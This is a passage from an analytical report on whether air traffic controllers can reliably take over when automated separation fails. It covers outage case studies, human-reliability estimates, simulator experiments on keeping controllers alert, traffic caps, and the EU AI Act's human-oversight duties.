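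| A European centre, undated | Sixty data and voice lines | 6 to 8 hours | Ordinary telephone numbers, which supervisors had to hand out |

Seattle's controllers restored a limited service within a few minutes because their emergency radio did not depend on the failed computers. At the European centre, losing the lines also cut the controllers' direct connections to airports. They had always reached the airports with speed-dial buttons and didn't have the full numbers to hand. Traffic was light, so the delay did little harm.

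The centres differed in how well they separated main equipment from backup equipment. One had two identical equipment rooms, and if a system in one room failed, its duplicate in the other took over automatically. Another kept main and backup equipment in the same cabinets, where a single fire could presumably destroy both. Even careful separation left some risks. Staff at one centre had recently realised that error messages from a faulty component could clog a local network and disable forty neighbouring workstations. Engineers would have received one warning, which they could easily have missed among the many that needed no action. The centre has since dealt with this hazard.

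Only two of the four centres had written procedures for controllers to follow when the centre's own systems failed, although all four had them for aircraft emergencies. One of the two had prepared "fallback briefs" for every fault scenario it had identified, with different versions for controllers, supervisors and managers. Each brief described the fault's main effects and the steps needed to keep the service safe. Staff had used some of them successfully. But controllers might be unfamiliar with the procedures or have had no refresher training in them. If someone had to look up a procedure during an outage, support staff would do it.

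A brief for each known fault works only if people can tell which fault they have. Shorrock and Straeter describe a solution from nuclear power, where operators also have procedures that start from symptoms. An air traffic version might start with aircraft on the display not following instructions, and guide the controller to a safe response before anyone knows the cause.

Training was patchier than the procedures. Controllers at one centre practised with the backup telephone system twice a month and had refresher training in aircraft emergencies, but not in recovering from system failures. Staff at two centres said that older controllers, but not newer ones, had learned procedural control, which uses pilots' reports of position, height and time to separate aircraft without radar. New controllers at one centre were told that a total loss of radar was impossible, so they weren't trained for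 it. Controllers at other centres practised for radar failure in initial training and every year afterwards.

Some interviewees recognised Bainbridge's irony in their own work, because reliable new equipment gave them few chances to practise recovering from a breakdown. One centre had only just enough staff to cover its working positions and found it hard to release anyone for simulator training. It would also have been short of staff in a major failure, which would require more people than usual.

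These interviews are more than 20 years old and cover too few centres to show how common each weakness was or is. They still show what to ask for when someone claims that a human fallback exists: the written procedure, the date each controller last practised it, and the equipment they would use.

### The Recovery from Automation Failure Tool

Shorrock and Straeter turned their findings into a method called the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool, or RAFT. A group uses it during a system's design to work through how people would probably respond if part of the system failed. The group traces a failure from its cause to its outcome and considers at each step how conditions such as workload, training, staffing and the display would help or hinder recovery.

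Suppose the computer that merges data from several radars stops working. RAFT distinguishes this technical failure from the "functional disturbance" it causes, which is what the controller experiences. At one of the centres, every radar picture would freeze and show a yellow cross. The short-term conflict alert relies on the same merged data, so the group would have to count the alert as lost too. The group would then consider how many aircraft the failure exposes to danger and for how long.

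During the recovery, controllers detect the disturbance, interpret it and limit its effects on traffic, while engineers detect the fault, diagnose it and correct it. The group also has to consider how the two teams would keep each other informed. One controller complained that at his centre, a message had to go from controller to supervisor to system manager to technician. Finally, the group asks whether the recovery would work, whether it would cause new problems and, if it failed, whether there would be time for another attempt.

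RAFT's main strength is that it makes designers describe the recovery instead of assuming it. But its answers are only as good as the group's judgement, and it doesn't produce a tested success rate. Shorrock and Straeter recommended applying and testing it further, and suggested checking its predictions against people's performance in simulators or in service.

### Why reducing traffic does so much of the work

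In the first seconds of an outage, safety depends mainly on the clearances crews already have and on TCAS. Within minutes, controllers may be able to switch to a separate radio, use paper strips or send aircraft to holding patterns. These measures let them manage some traffic but seldom all of it, because a person can keep track of only so many aircraft even with good equipment. The organisation therefore has to reduce demand by slowing arrivals, holding departures or closing airspace.

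The FAA's routine policy is to ensure safety by slowing arrivals when staffing or equipment problems occur, as it has said repeatedly in its statements on Newark. The fallback is thus an organisation with the authority to stop traffic, including the managers who can order a stop, the neighbouring facilities that can accept aircraft, the engineers who make repairs and the airlines that must obey. A controller working alone has none of these powers beyond a single sector.

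The protection reduces capacity, sometimes for a day and sometimes for months, as at Newark. If automation allowed more aircraft into the same airspace, a stop would strand more passengers, and managers might hesitate longer before ordering one.

### What the outages leave untested

Controllers knew almost at once that something was wrong in nearly all of these cases, because a screen went blank or froze, or a radio went dead. These outages therefore provide little evidence about silent failures, which would not prompt a ground stop until someone noticed them. Shorrock and Straeter expected that as hardware became more reliable and centres used more software, total losses would make up a smaller share of failures, and corrupted or misleading data a larger one. Controllers at three centres already reported occasional problems with aircraft identities, and in some cases two aircraft could appear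 to have swapped places on the display.

The failures also affected data and communications rather than software that was separating aircraft. If separation software failed, stopping departures would reduce traffic over hours but would not resolve a conflict two minutes away.

Well-known outages are not a fair sample either. Investigators and journalists concentrate on failures that strand passengers, while successful recoveries often leave no public record. One centre in the EUROCONTROL study lost all its radar for 100 seconds early one morning. It imposed no traffic restrictions, and nobody filed an air traffic incident report. Counting such cases would raise the apparent success rate of human fallback, but they may not all be evidence of skill. This one may have ended well because there were few aircraft to separate. Degraded equipment has also contributed to disaster, as in the 2002 collision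 over Überlingen, when maintenance had disabled some of the control centre's systems.

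## How much risk reduction a human layer can be credited with

Outages show that people sometimes recover from failures, but not how often. Engineers who want to count a person as a safety layer need a rate, because they have to show in advance that accidents will be rare enough. With automation in front and a person behind it, the calculation is:

Rate of failures that get past both = rate at which the automation fails × probability that the person fails, given that the automation has failed

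To turn this into an accident rate, engineers multiply it by the probability that each remaining layer, such as TCAS, fails when every earlier layer has failed.

The person's failure rate is hard to estimate because it has to be the rate in cases where the automation has already failed. In the Ames simulations, the conflicts left to people were mostly those with the least warning. A success rate from ordinary days therefore reflects easier conflicts and better-prepared controllers, who have usually been following both aircraft for several minutes.

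### How a shared cause limits the benefit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose automation misses 1 conflict in 10,000. If the controller would miss 1 in 10 of those, 1 conflict in 100,000 gets past both. If the controller would miss half of them, 1 in 20,000 does, which is five times as many. An analyst who instead used the controller's record on ordinary days, say 1 miss in 1,000, would predict that 1 conflict in 10 million gets past both, which is too low by a factor of at least 100.

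So far, the example assumes that the controller can see what the automation missed. Now suppose that both use the same radar feed, and that errors in the feed, such as a wrong altitude, cause a tenth of the automation's misses. In those cases the controller sees the same wrong data and cannot spot the conflict. The automation misses 100 out of a million conflicts, and the table shows how many of those the controller also misses.

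| Controller's miss rate when the data are good | No shared cause | Radar feed causes 10 of the 100 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 55 |
| 10% | 10 | 19 |
| 1% | 1 | 10.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 |

With the shared feed, even a controller who never made a mistake would let 10 conflicts in a million through. Training that cut the controller's miss rate from 10% to 1% would remove 90% of the unresolved conflicts if there were no shared cause, but only 43% with the shared feed. The centre would need an independent source of position data to get below 10 in a million.

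Reliability engineers call the share of failures that come from a common cause the beta factor, which is 0.1 in this example. The standard version describes identical components, so applying it to a controller and a computer is an approximation. If *h* is the controller's miss rate when the data are good, then:

Probability that the person fails, given that the automation has failed = beta + (1 − beta) × *h*

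Shortle and Noh (2018), in *Barrier Analysis of an Aviation Safety Assessment Model*, looked for shared causes of failure among the barriers in the model the FAA uses to estimate accident risk in today's airspace. The barriers have an average failure probability of 0.28. Two successive barriers against a mid-air collision involve controllers, who first manage the conflict as it develops and, if that fails, try to resolve it once the aircraft are on a collision course. A radio failure or an overloaded controller could defeat both, so treating them as independent would count the same controller's protection twice. In 2018, Shortle and Noh were still working on how to model this dependence.

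### What the process industries allow

Chemical plants and refineries routinely use a method called layer of protection analysis to credit people with reducing risk. Analysts estimate, to the nearest power of ten, how often a dangerous sequence of events would begin. They then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent layer fails when needed. A layer that fails 1 time in 10 reduces the risk tenfold, and an operator who responds to an alarm can count as such a layer.

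Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives 1 in 10 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. It accepts that 1 in 100, but no better, may be achievable if a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. These figures are working assumptions for safety assessments, not measurements from a particular control room.

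A company that claims more than a tenfold reduction has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system. HSE cites industry guidance with several conditions for such alarms:

- The alarm is independent of the system that controls the process, unless that system also has safety status.
- The operator has a written response to each alarm that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and has trained in it.
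- The alarm stands out from others, has the highest priority and stays on view while it is active.
- The company states what workload and performance it expects of the operator, and verifies them.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020) applies the tenfold threshold to the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and the equipment the operator uses. Suppose the sensor and alarm together fail 5% of the time, the operator 10% and the shut-off valve 2%. The chain then fails about 16% of the time and reduces risk only about sixfold, even though the operator meets the typical standard.

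Some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with a hundredfold reduction, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013). One reason for giving no credit is that human error rates at a particular site are hard to measure, as *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs Updated 2011* (2011) explains. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* says that an operator's response to an alarm should never be the last line of defence.

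A controller supervising automated separation would have trouble meeting the conditions. The short-term conflict alert relies on the same surveillance data as the separation software, so the two aren't independent. The right clearance depends on the surrounding traffic, so the response can't be the same every time. A silent failure may not set off an alarm, in which case this kind of credit doesn't apply. Even a tenfold credit therefore looks generous for many takeovers in air traffic control.

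### EUROCONTROL's error rates for controllers

*CARA* (Kirwan and Gibson, 2007) sets out the technical basis for the Controller Action Reliability Assessment, a method designed specifically for controllers. An analyst divides a job into tasks and matches each with a generic task that has a base probability of error. *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases* (Gibson and Kirwan) lists these probabilities, including the following.

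| Generic task | Probability of error | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a unique, trusted alarm with both sound and a visual signal | 0.0004 | Not given |
| Identify a routine conflict | 0.01 | Provisional value |
| Solve a conflict of some complexity | 0.01 | Provisional value |
| Respond to a visual change on the display | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
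| Notice an unexpected change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The analyst then adjusts the base probability for poor working conditions:

Probability of error = base probability × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

M is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error rate, and A, from 0.05 to 1, is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies. Low vigilance, for example, has an M of 3. If the analyst sets A at 0.5, the multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 2, and the probability of overlooking an unexpected change rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

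The base figures suggest, roughly, that a controller's ordinary error rate could badly understate the chance of failure in a takeover. A controller who has to identify a routine conflict and then solve it fails at one step or the other about 2% of the time, compared with about 43% for a controller who has to notice an unexpected change and then solve a complex conflict under time pressure. Gibson and Kirwan did not make this calculation, and 43% is not an estimate for automated separation, because overlooking a changed altitude isn't the same as overlooking a conflict.

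A unique and trusted alarm would reduce the 43% failure rate to about 19%, because controllers would almost always notice the conflict but would find it no easier to solve. That is still nearly twice the typical failure rate for plant operators. The reduction also depends on controllers trusting the alarm, which is difficult when almost half of the conflict alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were false.

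Gibson and Kirwan give no multiplier for trust in the system or for degraded or unavailable equipment, two conditions on their list that are central to taking over from failed automation. They usually combined several measurements of a task with a geometric mean, which suits data spread over several powers of ten but gives a lower result than an ordinary average. For error rates of 0.001 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.01 and the ordinary average is about 0.05. If the situations that produced those two rates were equally common, controllers would make errors at a rate of about 0.05, so some of the base figures may be too low.

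When Gibson and Kirwan described the method, EUROCONTROL was still reviewing it and had not released it for use in assessments. They had tried it on three existing safety cases, the documents used to argue that a system is safe enough. For an aircraft landing system, the results were generally within a factor of ten of those from an older method, but they point out that this doesn't show either method is reliable. The trials may have been more useful for design, because they drew attention to how much a dedicated audible alarm could improve a controller's response.

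### What the risk studies of automated separation leave out

An event tree starts with a conflict and branches at each layer, depending on whether the layer works. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path, such as the controller's failure rate, to find how often it ends in a collision. Volovoi (2011) notes in *A Conceptual and Computational Framework* that these probabilities have to come from outside the tree.

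In *Safety and sensitivity analysis of the advanced airspace concept for nextgen*, Shortle, Sherry and colleagues (2012) modeled NASA's plan for automated separation with an event tree that also tracked time. When they varied the model's inputs, one of the critical inputs was the failure probability of the transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and height. *Methodology for Collision Risk Assessment of Aircraft with Diverse Collision Avoidance Capabilities* (2020), a dissertation from George Mason University, also found that transponder reliability strongly affects collision risk.

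A related NASA study, Thipphavong's *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, shows why the transponder matters so much. It simulates the equipment that locates aircraft, the two layers of separation software, TCAS, and the pilots' lookout. Controllers would handle emergencies under NASA's plan, but the simulation doesn't include them, so it gives them no credit for reducing risk.

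About 2.9 in every 100 million trials ended in a near-collision. In 2.7 of those 2.9, the ground system could not locate at least one of the aircraft, and TCAS and the pilots then failed to avoid the other. Ground surveillance and TCAS both need a working transponder, so a broken one can contribute to both of their failures, but not to the pilots'. Only about 0.17 of the 2.9 came from conflicts that both layers of software failed to detect even though they could locate the aircraft.

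These figures show roughly how much a controller could add. Catching every conflict that both layers of software had missed would reduce near-collisions by only about 6%. Catching half of the conflicts involving an aircraft the system could not locate would reduce them by almost half. Thipphavong mentions that controllers could use the radar echo from an aircraft with a failed transponder, but did not model this. An ordinary radar echo doesn't show an aircraft's height, so controllers would lack some of the most important data in the situation where they could help most.

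The results also depend heavily on uncertain inputs.

| Change to the simulation | Average time between near-collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 87 years |
| Transponders fail 10 times as often | 53 years |
| Transponders fail 100 times as often | 3 years |
| Pilots' lookout fails 50% of the time instead of 30% | 46 years |
| Both software layers are 20% more likely to fail to detect a conflict | 45 years |

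The last result is surprising because undetected conflicts caused so few of the original near-collisions. It probably arises because the software checks for conflicts every 30 seconds and misses one only if every check fails, so a small increase in the chance of failure at each check compounds over several minutes. Undetected conflicts would then account for about half of all near-collisions, and a controller who could catch them would be worth far more than the 6% suggests. A modest error in one software figure can therefore change the value of the human layer several times over.

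Another assumption implicitly gives credit for recovery from early failures. The simulation ignores any component failure that occurs more than eight minutes before the aircraft would meet, on the assumption that monitoring equipment has identified it and the system has dealt with it. In practice, a person might have to do some of this work and might not succeed.

Shortle and Zhang (2014), in *Safety Comparison of Centralized and Distributed Aircraft Separation Assurance Concepts*, examined whether a failure on the ground is worse than a failure on one aircraft because it affects many aircraft at once. They found that, for the same average number of separation losses, the number varies more with a ground-based system, but the difference is negligible when losses are rare. They concluded that shared ground failures do not seriously weaken the case for a ground-based system. This is less reassuring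 about a human fallback than about the equipment, because a controller who could solve four conflicts spread over an hour might solve only one or two if all four came together. The controller's failure rate may therefore be higher after a shared ground failure, even if the average number of conflicts is the same.

### What it would take to prove a number

If a takeover fails with probability *p*, the probability of *n* independent successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run of successes long enough that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were *p*. For small rates, this takes about 3 ÷ *p* successes in a row, which statisticians call the rule of three.

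| Claimed failure rate | Takeovers needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 |
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the number needed for the 1% claim to about 470.

The Newark approach area had 22 fully certified controllers after the outages of 2025. If each of them had faced one surprise failure in a simulator and all 22 had recovered, the true failure rate could have been as high as 13%. Even that perfect result would not have shown that the rate was as low as the 1 in 10 that process plants typically assume. Testers could combine results from several facilities, but only if the traffic, equipment and training were similar enough.

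Testing each controller many times is a poor substitute for testing more controllers. If thirty controllers each complete ten takeovers, the 300 results are not independent, because some people are consistently better than others. In the 2025 experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, about 37% of the variation in whether students resolved a missed conflict was between students. If controllers varied as much, a standard correction would give the 300 results the statistical weight of about 70 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 4%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent results would support.

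The correction doesn't account for surprise. After the first failure, people know that the automation can fail and have practised responding, so their later attempts are better evidence of how controllers perform when warned than when surprised. Each person's first unexpected takeover is the most relevant result for a claim about rare failures in service, and testers can't repeat it with the same person.

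The tests also have to match the conditions the claim covers. Three hundred recoveries from a blank screen provide almost no evidence about conflicts the software misses without warning, and recoveries in light traffic don't show what would happen at peak traffic. If skills fade as controllers spend longer supervising automation, a result from the first year may be out of date by the fifth.

### What people add beyond the listed failures

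All these methods begin with a list of failures and estimate how often a person would fail to stop them. Hollnagel and Dekker could fairly object that this undervalues the adjustments people make to keep a system working. A controller might slow an aircraft because a storm is building, and the conflict this prevents is never counted. Engineers restored the UK's flight-planning system in 2023 after a fault disabled both the main computer and its backup.

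*2020 Foresight*, an article on plans for European air traffic, distinguishes between systems that create danger and systems that reduce existing danger. A nuclear power station creates danger, so a safety analyst cares mainly about how it can fail. An airbag reduces the dangers of driving, so its safety value also depends on how much protection it gives when it works. Air traffic control is more like the airbag, so an analysis that counted only controllers' errors would leave out most of their contribution to safety.

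In the process industries, HSE doesn't normally treat ordinary alarms as safety systems, but it recognises that they help operators reduce how often the safety systems have to act. A control centre could similarly count some of a controller's preventive work as a reduction in the number of conflicts that the automation has to solve. It could estimate the reduction by replaying recorded traffic without the controller's interventions and counting the extra conflicts.

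The centre would also have to count the problems that people cause, such as the clashes between controllers' solutions and the software's in the Ames simulations. If engineers measured the automation's failure rate while controllers were already preventing difficult conflicts, that rate includes the controllers' help, and crediting them separately for it would count the same benefit twice. Preventive work depends on being involved in handling the traffic, so a person on standby would do much less of it.

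Failures that nobody has listed are harder to count. An independent team could invent faults that neither the designers nor the controllers expected. This would provide some evidence, but nobody can know how well those faults represent future ones. Past recoveries show that people can solve unforeseen problems, but not how often they do. The possibility of such failures is a good reason to keep a capable person in the control room, but it doesn't justify putting a number on that person's contribution in the safety calculation. An organisation should not use this unquantified benefit to justify less reliable automation or more traffic.

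## Measures that keep controllers able to take over

A control centre can make a successful takeover more likely by keeping controllers' attention on the traffic, preserving their skills, or limiting how much traffic they would have to take over. Most of the experiments are about attention and usually follow people for no more than an hour or two.

### Questions and fictional aircraft

*Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) tested whether questions about the traffic could prepare people to take over from automation. At Delft University of Technology, eight students and staff members, none of them professional controllers, watched a fully automated system run a simplified sector with about 12 aircraft. Roughly every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar display, and they had 30 seconds to answer it. The questions ranged in difficulty from facts on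 the screen, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type, to predictions, such as whether a conflict would become critical in a given number of minutes.

After 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, an alarm sounded, and both the automation and the questions stopped. Participants then had to separate the aircraft by hand. About a minute after the failure, they rated their workload lower if they had been answering the harder set of questions. The harder questions seemed to help most after the longer period.

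The lower workload did not clearly lead to better control. There was no significant difference between the two sets of questions in how close aircraft came to each other, how long conflict alerts lasted or how many instructions participants gave. No aircraft lost separation in any run, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a safety benefit. The experiment also had no condition without questions, so it can't show that asking questions is better than asking none. Kim and colleagues doubt that their tool suits a working control room, because it distracts people and gives them no practice at controlling traffic. They suggest using it in training instead.

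For *Gamification*, a master's thesis at the same university, Badea (2021) borrowed an idea from airport security. Some airports project images of weapons onto x-rays of luggage so that screeners see threats more often. In Badea's experiment, eight participants steered about two fictional aircraft at a time among roughly 11 real ones, which the automation controlled. Another eight only supervised the automation. After 67 minutes, the automation signalled that it had failed, the fictional aircraft disappeared and both groups took over.

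The participants who had steered fictional aircraft reported higher concentration, but some found the extra aircraft distracting. They did not respond significantly faster to the failure message or route aircraft significantly more directly afterwards. Before the failure, the automation had also made seven visible mistakes, such as sending an aircraft out of the sector at the wrong point. Everyone in both groups reported all seven, so the fictional aircraft could not have improved detection. Most participants said that the mistakes, and knowing to expect them, had helped them stay alert. A mistake every ten minutes would be unacceptable in service, so the experiment provides little evidence about the long uneventful periods that fictional aircraft are meant to make less monotonous.

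### A tool for checking the automation

Controllers can check whether two aircraft will come too close by drawing a range-and-bearing line between them on the display. *Reducing the costs of automation failure by providing voluntary automation checking tools* (Bowden, Long and Loft, 2024), a University of Western Australia study, examined whether people would use such a tool to catch an automation failure. One group supervised automation that resolved conflicts but failed once, and they could use the line whenever they wanted. A second group had the same automation without the line, and a third had the line but found and resolved conflicts themselves.

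People who supervised with the line stepped in sooner and raised fewer false alarms than those who supervised without it, but they were still slower to act than the people working manually. Both groups with the line started using it on the critical pair at about the same time, so too little checking doesn't seem to explain the delay. The researchers suggest that the supervisors hesitated because the line showed a conflict while the automation, which had made no mistakes until then, showed none.

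This delay may be easier to fix than a failure to look. A centre could train controllers to separate the aircraft first and investigate the disagreement later, since an unnecessary 1,000-foot climb usually does little harm. The line won't help, though, if it uses the same position data as the automation and the data are wrong, because both will have the same error.

### Handing work back at intervals

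Adaptive automation takes on more or less of the work while people are doing a task. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) provides the best evidence that this helps people notice failures. In a flight simulation, participants did two tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they had to watch for failures of the automation. They detected few failures during the first 40 minutes.

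One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been detecting too few failures switched to manual monitoring. When the automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than before. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts or how often a controller would need another manual period. It also didn't test whether people could take over after noticing a failure.

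Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, studied how well people worked by hand between periods of automation. Eight participants guided simulated aircraft to two airports while monitoring a gauge. The automation switched on when they monitored the gauge badly, a sign of overload, and switched off when they monitored it well.

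During the manual periods, participants landed more aircraft when the automation had been gathering or analysing information than when it had been recommending decisions or controlling aircraft near the airports. The numbers of conflicts and collisions did not differ significantly. Perry and colleagues suggest that people who had followed recommendations needed time to go back to finding conflicts themselves. But they mention that the automation stayed on longer when it was recommending decisions. That would have left less time to land aircraft manually, which could explain part of the difference.

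This kind of switching also gives controllers the wrong practice for an emergency. The automation takes over in busy periods and returns the work in quiet ones, so controllers rarely handle heavy traffic by hand. If the automation fails while they are overloaded, they have to take over in the conditions they have practised least. Returning work during busy periods would give better practice but could be dangerous. In the 2025 experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students missed more of the automation's failures when their workload rose.

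Johnson (2025) found in *Teaming With Technology* that, across 35 studies from several industries, adaptive automation improved safety and the handling of failures by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). The benefit is modest, and the measure combines responses to failures with situation awareness scores. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance soon after people had used adaptive automation. One found no significant difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

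### Automation adjusted by brain signals

Handing work back on a fixed schedule may interrupt a controller who is already alert. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tried to hand it back only when attention was fading. Fourteen professional Italian controllers, with electrodes on their scalps, supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute runs. In one run, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, software estimated their vigilance from their brain signals and could change the level every five minutes.

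At the lower level, controllers accepted aircraft and resolved conflicts themselves. The display highlighted aircraft they hadn't looked at recently and showed them questions about the traffic. Their sector also became larger.

| Measure | Fixed automation | Adjusted automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time at low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |

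The differences in the average score and in the time at low vigilance were statistically significant, but the researchers did not test the difference in the decline. When the automation adjusted to controllers, they also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner.

It is less clear that the vigilance score measures readiness to take over. The software was trained to recognise high vigilance from the first five minutes of a calibration session, when controllers answered two questions, and low vigilance from the last five minutes, when they only watched. The score may therefore partly reflect whether controllers have something to do, and they had more to do when the automation was at its lower level. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure how well anyone took over from failed automation.

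The 2019 study's researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare their system with one that changed levels at random, so they could not tell whether the timing matters or whether controllers just benefit from having more work. *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998) included a "yoked" group for this kind of comparison, in which each person got the changes triggered by somebody else's signals. If the timing makes little difference, a centre could change levels by the clock, without electrodes or individual calibration. Four of the 2019 study's ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, a brain-monitoring company, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

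### Scheduled manual work and failure training

Bainbridge proposed that operators work by hand for part of every shift, which requires no sensors. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that ten minutes of manual work can help people notice failures, but controllers would probably need much more to preserve the skill of separating aircraft in a full sector.

Manual work also reduces capacity if the automation normally handles more traffic than a person can. Suppose an automated sector holds 36 aircraft and a manual one holds 18. If each controller works manually for one hour in six and the centre staggers these hours, one sector in six runs at half capacity at any time, and the centre loses about 8% of its capacity. The effect on traffic could be larger, because a flight crosses several sectors and the one under manual control can delay the whole route. Scheduling the practice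 at night would avoid most of the delays, but controllers would then practise with light traffic.

A simulator can reproduce a failure at peak traffic without putting anyone in danger. To resemble a real takeover, a simulator exercise should start with a long period of supervision, and the controller shouldn't know when the failure will come or what kind it will be. It should include conflicts the software misses without warning as well as blank screens. One exercise is unlikely to be enough. In Sethumadhavan's experiment in Texas, even after experiencing one failure, people who had been using more automation were slower to notice the next than those who had been using less.

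The main drawback of this training is the staff time it takes. If the 22 fully certified controllers in the Newark approach area each spent four days a year in a simulator, someone would have to cover 88 shifts. As Shorrock and Straeter found at one European centre, the places with the fewest spare staff may be the least able to train for failures. Neither Sethumadhavan's experiment nor the Delft studies followed people long enough to show how often controllers would need to repeat the training.

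### Traffic caps

A traffic cap limits how many aircraft a controller could suddenly have to take over. The safest cap is the number a person can handle unaided, but a centre might go somewhat higher if it can stop new aircraft from entering a sector when the automation fails. If aircraft are spread evenly along their routes, the waiting time is:

Time until traffic is manageable = time to cross the sector × (1 − manageable number ÷ cap)

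The table compares a controller who can manage 18 aircraft with one who is out of practice and can manage only 14. It uses the aircraft limits from NASA's 2012 staged study and assumes that aircraft take 20 minutes to cross the sector.

| Cap | Increase over today's 18 | Minutes until 18 remain | Minutes until 14 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | None | 0 | 4.4 |
| 22 | 22% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 27 | 50% | 6.7 | 9.6 |
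| 36 | 100% | 10.0 | 12.2 |

NASA's software generally resolved conflicts when they were eight to ten minutes away, so most aircraft should stay clear of each other for about eight minutes after the software stops. With a cap of 27 aircraft, traffic would become manageable within that time for a controller who can handle 18, but not for one who can handle only 14. The right cap depends on how many aircraft controllers can still manage after months or years of supervising. A centre would have to test them regularly and lower the cap if their performance declined.

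This calculation applies only to announced failures that leave position data and communications intact. A cap also helps with silent failures because controllers have fewer aircraft to check. Reducing the number of aircraft from 36 to 18 cuts the number of possible pairs from 630 to 153.

### Automatic safety nets

An independent safety net works out how to resolve a conflict without waiting for a controller to understand the situation. TCAS does this in the cockpit, and the tactical software in NASA's plan would do it from the ground. For a conflict less than two minutes away, a safety net is a better choice than a controller who has been supervising, because the controller may need most of that time to issue a clearance.

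Safety nets fail too, sometimes for the same reason as the layers before them. In September 2006, a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over the Brazilian Amazon, killing all 154 people on the 737. The business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting, so TCAS could not warn either crew and the controllers no longer received the jet's reported height. The controllers did not separate the two aircraft.

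A safety net's instructions can also conflict with a controller's. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, the controller told one crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS instructed that crew to climb and the other crew to descend. The first crew followed the controller and the second followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and all 71 people on board died. The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given the crews.

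Today's rules reduce this danger by giving TCAS priority. Once pilots report an advisory, the controller stops giving them instructions that would change their flight path. Ground-based automated separation would need an equally clear rule to prevent clashes like those between controllers and software in the Ames simulations. Controllers' displays would also have to show which aircraft the safety net was already redirecting.

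People may also become less watchful when they have another automated aid. In the 2025 experiment by Bowden and colleagues, when both aids failed, people with both highlighting and automatic resolution were more likely to miss the failure than people with only automatic resolution. A centre should therefore test how controllers perform when the safety net fails along with the main automation.

A sector still needs someone to run it even when the safety net works. TCAS can keep two aircraft from colliding, but it doesn't return them to their routes or manage the rest of the traffic. If the main automation is down for an hour, the centre still needs either controllers or separate backup automation that can handle the remaining aircraft.

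### What readiness costs

The National Research Council panel listed improved safety, greater efficiency, lower costs and smaller staffs among the reasons for automating air traffic control. Most measures that keep controllers ready to take over reduce some of the efficiency or savings. Manual periods and traffic caps reduce capacity, simulator training takes controllers off shift, and adaptive automation assigns them work the software could have done. A checking tool and an independent safety net are partial exceptions because they can help without reducing traffic, but a centre still has to pay for them and train people to use them.

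How much these measures reduce the benefit of automation depends on why a centre bought it. A centre that wanted fewer errors at today's traffic levels can keep its present caps and staff and still get most of the benefit. But if it wanted to double the traffic or employ fewer controllers, the caps and training needed for human fallback could cancel much of the benefit. Managers would then have a strong reason to relax them, especially after several years without a failure. A centre that intends to rely on its controllers should therefore include the cost of keeping them ready when it decides whether to buy the automation.

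## What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers, tested against the evidence

Managers have reasons to let controllers' readiness slip once automation has worked well for years, so regulators' requirements matter a great deal. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or safety components of them. Others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

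### What providers and deployers have to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In air traffic control, the software company would be the provider and the control centre the deployer.

The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider must design the system, including its displays and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 14(4), the people who oversee the system must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

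- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies, faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

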